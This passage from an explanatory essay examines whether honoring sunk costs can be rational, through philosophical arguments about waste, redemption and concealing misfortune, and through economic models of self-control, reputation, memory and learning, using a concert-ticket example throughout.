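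A pill that erased all memory of the ticket would separate the wish to avoid guilt from the wish to avoid waste. (Kauppinen uses similar pills in other examples.) A fan who only wanted to avoid guilt could take the pill and stay home, but one who minded the waste itself would still have a reason to go. Guilt also can't justify the belief that produces it. Bass makes this point about promises, arguing that a person who didn't already value keeping them would feel no regret at breaking one.

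### Can going redeem the ticket?

In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), Thomas Kelly defends some of the behavior that people describe as honoring sunk costs. He argues that what we do now can determine whether past sacrifices were in vain. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his central case, in which other people have worked on a valuable project that they can no longer complete. You can "redeem" their efforts by finishing it, and it seems reasonable to want to.

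This does not require changing the past. Kauppinen borrows the philosopher Arthur Danto's observation that nobody in 1618 could have known the Thirty Years War had begun, because that depended on what happened later. In one of Kauppinen's cases, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction chooses between two equally good jobs. One involves helping young people with addictions, and taking it would turn his worst years into a source of insight. On Kauppinen's principle, those years are not a sunk cost, because the lawyer can still change what they are worth to him.

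The Prindle Institute (2022) brought Kelly's idea into a discussion of a concert ticket, but the idea doesn't suit a ticket well. Weatherson objected that Kelly needed a fuller account of which past acts are worth redeeming. He gave the example of the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark, a struggling hitter on a $5 million salary. Playing him every day did nothing to redeem the money. Weatherson also noted that Kelly tends to call the acts worth redeeming "sacrifices". Paying $40 for a night out is hardly a sacrifice, and the family paid for an enjoyable evening, which they won't get by driving 60 miles through a snowstorm.

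The idea fits long projects better. Bass imagines a composer halfway through a symphony whose finished movements are worth more as parts of the whole than on their own. Douglas Portmore argues that redeeming one's own self-sacrifices contributes in itself to one's welfare, and that this is one reason honoring "sunk costs" can be rational. A fan who had gone to every home game for twenty years might have a similar reason to go, but would have it even if this week's ticket had been free.

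Ying Liu (2024) holds in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* that redeeming a bad event reduces how heavily it weighs in the person's life as a whole. If we apply this to the ticket, staying home leaves the fan with the full loss of 40. Going brings a loss of 30, plus whatever part of the 40 remains unredeemed. Going is therefore better only if it redeems more than three quarters of the ticket price.

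A miserable evening is unlikely to do that. Liu also requires that something good come of the past loss, and thinks it imprudent to choose an option that redeems only a trivial misfortune. Liu says that even when people can recover part of a past cost, they go wrong if they ignore the further costs of recovering it or fail to compare doing so with their other options. A fan who thinks only about getting some use out of the ticket makes both mistakes.

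### Hiding a lost bet

Doody starts with a person who bought a $100 opera ticket two weeks ago and would now rather stay home. If they had found the ticket, they would stay home without hesitation, but because they bought it, they feel pressure to go. Doody asks where that pressure comes from, and he doesn't claim that going makes the purchase worthwhile.

Losing the money isn't enough to create the pressure to go. In another of Doody's cases, you go to the opera's ticket booth to change a $1,000 bill, and the agent mistakenly gives you nine $100 bills and a nonrefundable ticket. You are $100 poorer and have a ticket, just like someone who bought one, but Doody says he would feel no pressure to go. A deliberate purchase suggests that you wanted to go, or at least thought you probably would, but nobody can infer either from an accident.

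If you then stay home, you reveal what Doody calls diachronic misfortune. You suffer this when your series of choices leads to an outcome you consider worse than another those choices could have produced. Staying home with an unused ticket is worse than staying home with the $100. Diachronic misfortune needn't be anyone's fault. Ann suffers it every time she buys a ticket and it snows, although she chose well at each step.

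Misfortune alone doesn't create the pressure, either. Doody imagines renting an expensive raincoat for a camping trip on which it never rains. The rental was a waste, but you feel no urge to walk around in the raincoat, because everyone can see that the sun is out and wearing it would hide nothing. Going to the opera can hide your misfortune, because nobody can see that you would rather be at home.

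Doody hypothesizes that people feel pressure to go when staying home would reveal a misfortune that going could conceal. The misfortune may be a lost bet, such as a wrong guess about the weather or about how they would feel that night. It may also be a change of mind, as when someone buys a ticket to make themselves go and then no longer wants to. By going, they can tell others and themselves a believable story in which everything turned out as they wanted.

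In Thaler's example, Doody notes, the worse the storm, the harder it is to believe that anyone would rather drive through it than have stayed home without a ticket. In a blizzard so bad that the authorities have declared a state of emergency, nobody would believe it, and he thinks the pressure to go would disappear. If a ticket holder falls ill instead, he thinks the pressure may remain but is too weak to matter. The person stays home in both cases, so you couldn't tell them apart from attendance figures.

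Doody argues that it is reasonable to care about this because people choose whom to work with on little information, and someone who visibly loses bets or keeps changing their mind looks like a poor partner. Over time, people have come to want a flattering story about themselves for its own sake, much as they enjoy artificial sweetener even though it lacks the calories that made sweetness worth liking. In a companion paper, he adds that rationality requires only that we do what is best given everything we care about now, including how our past choices look, so no special rule has to bind our choices across time.

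This gives Carl a better answer to Kauppinen, because he can now name a difference between staying home with a free ticket and with one he bought. But the evolutionary history of a desire can explain why people have it without showing how much weight they should give it. In the example, concealing a bad guess about the weather would have to be worth more than 30 to justify the drive, which is a lot.

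The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making* (Mattei, 2025) reports three preregistered studies in which people persisted to protect their reputation and relationships, which supports the idea that the motive is social. But Mattei also found that escalation faded without an audience or obligation, whereas Doody thinks people have absorbed the desire so deeply that it affects them even in private. Olivola's cake experiment poses the same problem for Doody's hypothesis as for the self-justification theory.

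### Is that really honoring sunk costs?

An obvious objection is that Doody's opera-goer goes to keep up appearances, not because of the $100. Doody raises this objection himself, using the example of a world in which unused opera tickets explode. It would be rational to use your ticket there, but that wouldn't show that honoring sunk costs is rational.

He replies that paying and exploding are only accidentally connected, whereas having paid is part of what makes staying home a visible misfortune. He says one cannot imagine sinking costs into an opera ticket and then staying home without revealing a misfortune. This is true only if "sinking costs" means paying on purpose. In his own case of the mistaken change, the $100 is gone, but staying home doesn't reveal any misfortune.

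Doody's remaining answer, which follows Kelly, is a dilemma. If honoring sunk costs means acting for no reason except that one has paid, it may be irrational, but Doody doubts that anyone does it. If the term also covers the textbook cases, people do it all the time, but it isn't always irrational. A fallacy has to be both irrational and common, so he concludes that there is no sunk cost fallacy.

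The dilemma depends on Doody being right about people's motives. If some fans go because the money they lost makes the storm feel milder, as in Thaler's derivation, then their mistake is common and Doody has not defended it. The same is true of those who simply hate waste, unless Kauppinen is wrong and waste is bad in itself. Published responses to Doody have been brief. Liu, for instance, cites the paper in a note as an alternative strategy but does not assess it.

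Doody concedes that the textbooks are right about anyone whose main aim is to make money. He thinks their advice is wrong only for people who also care how their past choices look.

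## Can a habit of honoring sunk costs serve an agent well?

Even if driving through a storm because of the $40 is a mistake, people who tend to make that mistake might do better over a lifetime than people who never do. The drive can be judged by what the fan can gain from it tonight, but judging the habit requires asking how the fan fares whenever the habit has an effect, including when other people act differently because they expect it.

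In 1993, Nozick imagined a pill that would stop us from ever honoring sunk costs. Hong and Zhao (2015) quote him in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Disciplining Device* as thinking we might be ill advised to accept it. Someone could refuse the pill and still admit that on some nights they will go out when they should stay home. Carl's habit of using his ticket in any weather leaves him worse off, so the case for refusing the pill depends on the habit bringing gains elsewhere.

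### Getting out of the door

Nozick looked for those gains in self-control. He imagines wanting to see many plays and concerts but knowing that he often won't feel like going out when the evening comes. His solution, quoted in Walton's *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste* (2002), is to buy tickets in advance, even though the box office will still have some on the night. He will go more often because he won't want to waste the money. If the tendency is irrational, Nozick says, "it can be rationally utilized to check and overcome another irrationality."

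The other irrationality here is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Suppose, with invented figures, that a concert is worth 80 to someone, the effort of going out counts as 50 against it, and the ticket costs 10. A week ahead, going looks worthwhile. On the evening itself the effort is immediate, and the person counts the later benefit at half, as 40. Even with the ticket already bought, going comes to 40 − 50 = −10, so they stay home unless wasting the ticket feels worse than losing 10.

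David Ramsay Steele replied in 1996 that Nozick's case doesn't depend on honoring sunk costs. As Walton reports the argument, someone who buys early doesn't have to pay on the night, so the purchase changes the later decision. Suppose the effort is only 35. Going is then worth 40 − 35 − 10 = −5 without a ticket and 40 − 35 = +5 with one, so a person who ignores sunk costs would go only if they already had a ticket.

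Steele is right about part of the effect, but when the effort is 50, removing the price from the evening's decision isn't enough, and only a dislike of waste will get the person out. Giving Nozick free tickets in advance would show how much each part matters. If he used them as often as tickets he had paid for, Steele would be right about the whole effect. The field trials suggest that having paid usually adds little.

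A dislike of waste also has to be the right strength. Someone who holds a ticket ought to go whenever the effort is below 80, but with this much present bias they go only when it is below 40. A dislike of waste equal to 40 would cancel the bias. A stronger one would make them go on evenings when they should stay in. Any dislike of waste harms a person who has no present bias. Zhang, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Sunk Cost Effect, Self-Control, and Contract Design*, find a similar trade-off in a model of health clubs and online courses, where the sunk cost effect commits customers to using what they have bought but leaves them less flexible.

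Nozick took the tendency as given, while Hong and Zhao tried to explain how present bias and forgetting could together produce it. In their model, someone starts a project, learns how likely it is to succeed, and can then do something costly that leaves a trace without improving the odds. One of their examples is a gangster getting a painful tattoo. Later the person remembers the trace but not the odds, and has to decide whether to bear the cost of finishing.

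Suppose success is worth 100, the chance of success is either 80 or 50 percent, and the person counts later rewards at half their value. If the chance is 80 percent, the earlier self wants the project finished at any cost up to 80. The later self would accept a cost of at most 40 if it knew the odds were good and 25 if it knew they were bad. Since the later self always does too little, the earlier self wants it to believe the odds are good even when they aren't. The later self therefore learns nothing from a note saying "this will work", because the earlier self would have written it either way.

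A costly trace can be more convincing than a note. Hong and Zhao assume that people with good odds find it easier to leave one, so at some level of cost, people with worse odds won't find it worth faking. The later self can then infer good odds from a large sunk cost, and is more likely to continue. Without present bias, the two selves want the same thing, so the later self can believe the note and the earlier self doesn't need to waste money on a signal.

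The published version, *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* (2018), also covers milder present bias, where sunk costs can help a person's successive selves coordinate. It reports a laboratory experiment whose results fit the model. But the model assumes that the person remembers the tattoo and has forgotten whether the project was any good. It fits a ticket badly, because people who will enjoy the game find it no easier to pay $40 than people who won't.

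### A reputation for finishing things

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that concern for reputation can make it rational to let past costs influence a choice. A builder who always finishes what he starts is a safer partner, and a company that never abandons a market discourages rivals.

Sunk costs can deter rivals even if nobody honors them. Cabral and Ross (2007), in *Are Sunk Costs a Barrier to Entry?*, show that money sunk into entering a market may commit a firm to staying, so that established firms react less aggressively. Suppose a price war cuts revenue to 30 a year, running a factory costs 20, and renting one costs another 15. A firm that rents its factory loses 5 a year and leaves. A firm that has already bought one and can't resell it makes 10 a year by staying, so it stays, following the textbook advice to ignore the purchase price.

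An agent can benefit from honoring sunk costs only if other people rely on its doing so. In his Tanner lecture *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick compares principles to contracts. If others can count on you to resist later temptations, they will take risks for you that they would otherwise avoid. He also notes that people may be unable to check whether you are following a subtle principle, so a cruder one can reassure them more. This gives some appeal to the blunt rule of finishing what you have paid for, because a partner can check it more easily than a rule of finishing whenever that is worthwhile.

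Weatherson doubts that this makes the acts themselves rational. He compares honoring sunk costs to throwing your steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. This can work, but it becomes a very bad strategy if circumstances change a little. The economist John Quiggin suggested in the comments that costs which look sunk may really be investments in reputation. If so, a fan who goes to protect a reputation is pursuing a future benefit, which is consistent with standard theory. It is harder to justify going when nobody will ever know.

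Nozick's lecture contains a partial answer. He says that for most people, the easiest and most convincing way to seem to have a principle is to have it. He would also hesitate to rely on someone who held a principle only because it reassured others, since that person might drop it when offered enough money. So a sincere habit may benefit a person overall, even if following it brings no benefit when nobody is watching. That is a reason to want the habit, but it doesn't make driving through the snow unseen a good decision. The benefit also depends on an audience that values persistence more than good judgment, and many employers would rather have someone who knows when to stop.

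### When the price replaces a memory

People also forget why they began things. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, model an investor who estimates what a project is worth, pays to start it, and later learns what it will cost to finish. An investor who remembers the estimate finishes if it exceeds the remaining cost, whatever the starting cost was. One who has forgotten the estimate but remembers a high starting cost can infer that the project looked valuable, because otherwise they wouldn't have paid so much to start it.

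An example invented for this report shows how Thaler's pattern can arise without any error by the fans. Suppose fans' estimates of what a game is worth to them are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and a fan buys a ticket only if the estimate exceeds the price. A fan who has forgotten the estimate but remembers paying $40 can infer that it was between $40 and $100, which averages $70. A fan who has also forgotten the estimate but got the ticket as a gift can infer only the overall average of $50. If going out in the storm is as bad as losing $60, the fan who paid should go and the fan with the gift ticket should stay home.

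Once fans remember their estimates, whether they paid should no longer affect their decision. A fan whose estimate was $65 should go and one whose estimate was $45 should stay home. Buyers would still go more often than people given tickets at random, but purely because of selection, since two thirds of buyers have estimates above $60, compared with 40 percent of the others.

In the storm, forgetful buyers who use the price as a clue gain $10 on average compared with staying home. Buyers who remember their estimate gain about $13, because they go only when the game is worth the trip. The price is useful, but a poor substitute for the estimate. The family in Thaler's example is also unlikely to have forgotten how much they like basketball.

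Organizations forget more easily, because the people who made a decision leave. Baliga and Ely suggest this is why Lou Gerstner kept following his predecessor's restructuring plan when he became chief executive of IBM in 1993. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that past costs can preserve information from decisions made with more thought or better evidence than one has now.

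A high starting cost can also suggest that later costs will be high, in which case the investor should be less willing to continue. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect, and they call the opposite tendency the Concorde effect. Which effect is stronger depends on the project.

They tested the theory on 100 business students, who each made 20 investment decisions. Each project was worth 7 or 12 points, and cost 1 or 6 to start and 1 or 10 to finish. The students made all their starting decisions before returning to finish any project. At that stage they saw the starting cost and two possible values, but weren't reminded which value was the true one. In some rounds the two values were the same, so the students had nothing to remember.

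The revealing cases were those where finishing cost 10. A student who had paid 6 to start could infer that the project was worth 12, because one worth 7 could never have made a profit. A student who had paid 1 couldn't tell which value it had, and the average of 9.5 didn't justify spending another 10. As predicted, students who had to rely on memory were roughly 20 to 30 percent more likely to finish when the starting cost was high.

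When the students had full information, however, a high starting cost made them less likely to finish, although the theory predicts no effect. Baliga and Ely suggest that the students had learned from experience to treat a large early cost as a warning of overruns. This may be true, but it adds a second habit to the theory after the results were known. The experiment shows that people can use a sunk cost as evidence, which is different from going to a game to avoid wasting a ticket.

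### Learning by finishing

Gwern Branwen argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that many apparent cases of the fallacy in individuals reflect a learning strategy, and that there is little evidence the fallacy harms them. Branwen draws partly on a 2008 paper by Felix Hoeffler, who proposed that people who honor sunk costs give up some immediate gain to learn faster. Someone who abandons every project as soon as a more promising one appears never finds out what a finished project is worth. If new projects always look better than they are, that person may never finish anything.

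Past spending can also show how much work remains. If a chest is buried under one of ten plots and you have dug up nine without finding it, you should dig the tenth, because the chest must be there. McAfee and colleagues, whom Branwen quotes at length, argue that past investment is irrelevant to the odds only if every step has the same chance of success, as when you roll a die repeatedly for a six. They add that money and time are limited. A person near retirement has fewer years to recover the time and money that starting again takes.

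None of this supports persistence in general, because experience can be discouraging. In a survey that Baliga and Ely describe, petroleum geologists were less willing to keep exploring when a project had already drilled more dry wells. A good learner would persist with the chest but might well stop looking for oil. Thaler's family would learn little from going to another basketball game.

Branwen expects young people to honor sunk costs more, since they have more to learn. The evidence is mixed. Klaczynski and Cottrell found that correct answers rose from 16 percent among young children to 37 percent among adults, but Baron and colleagues found no difference by age among children. Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton thought young children and animals were less prone to the effect than adults, and they attributed the effect to people applying the rule "don't waste" too widely.

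They cited an experiment in which mother mice defended their litters according to how many pups they had at the time, not how many they had been raising. Later researchers, however, reported the fallacy in mice and rats. In *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) replied that this could be attrition bias, in which the least interested animals give up early, so those that have invested most were keener from the start.

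### Keeping to a choice

*Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) argues that people with incomplete preferences gain stability by sticking to a choice. It also applies the idea of incomplete preferences to other supposed anomalies, such as the endowment effect. IESE Business School summarizes the practical advantage as avoiding the costs and confusion of flip-flopping.

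Suppose a student can't rank a doctorate against law school. She starts the doctorate, switches to law, and switches back after a year. Neither switch went against her preferences, but she has lost a year and is clearly worse off than if she had stayed. She could have avoided this by staying put unless she definitely preferred the alternative. That rule gives weight to her earlier choice without making her give up anything she definitely prefers.

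It doesn't depend on how much she has spent, though. A student on a full scholarship has the same reason to stay as one who has paid $40,000. IESE's own example of useful persistence is Apple's Lisa, a $10,000 computer that failed. The Macintosh inherited the Lisa's windows, menus and mouse, but Apple could have reused those ideas whether or not it kept selling the Lisa. Examples of persistence that worked are also easy to pick out after the success is known.

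### Agents with better tools

An agent that can bind itself in other ways has less need to dislike waste. Nozick could give a friend $50 and let the friend keep it if Nozick skips a concert out of laziness, but not if he stays home because of a snowstorm. The friend would have to be able to tell laziness from a good excuse, so buying tickets may still be more convenient. More drastic methods, such as Ulysses having himself tied to a mast, remove the chance to change one's mind for good reasons as well as bad ones.

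The memory benefit disappears for anyone who keeps an honest record of what a project was worth and why. A person with severe present bias may not be able to trust their own notes, but they could ask someone else to estimate the project's worth. With good records, an agent can also work out directly whether continuing would teach it anything.

A reputation for finishing things is harder to replace. A builder can prove that he intends to finish by signing a contract with a penalty, which also lets both sides agree in advance when stopping is allowed. But contracts cost money to write and can't anticipate everything, so the reputation remains useful where partners can't check the reasons for stopping.

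Stability would matter even to an agent with all of these tools. With perfect records and enforceable contracts, the student still wouldn't know whether she prefers law to a doctorate, and she would need some way to avoid going back and forth.
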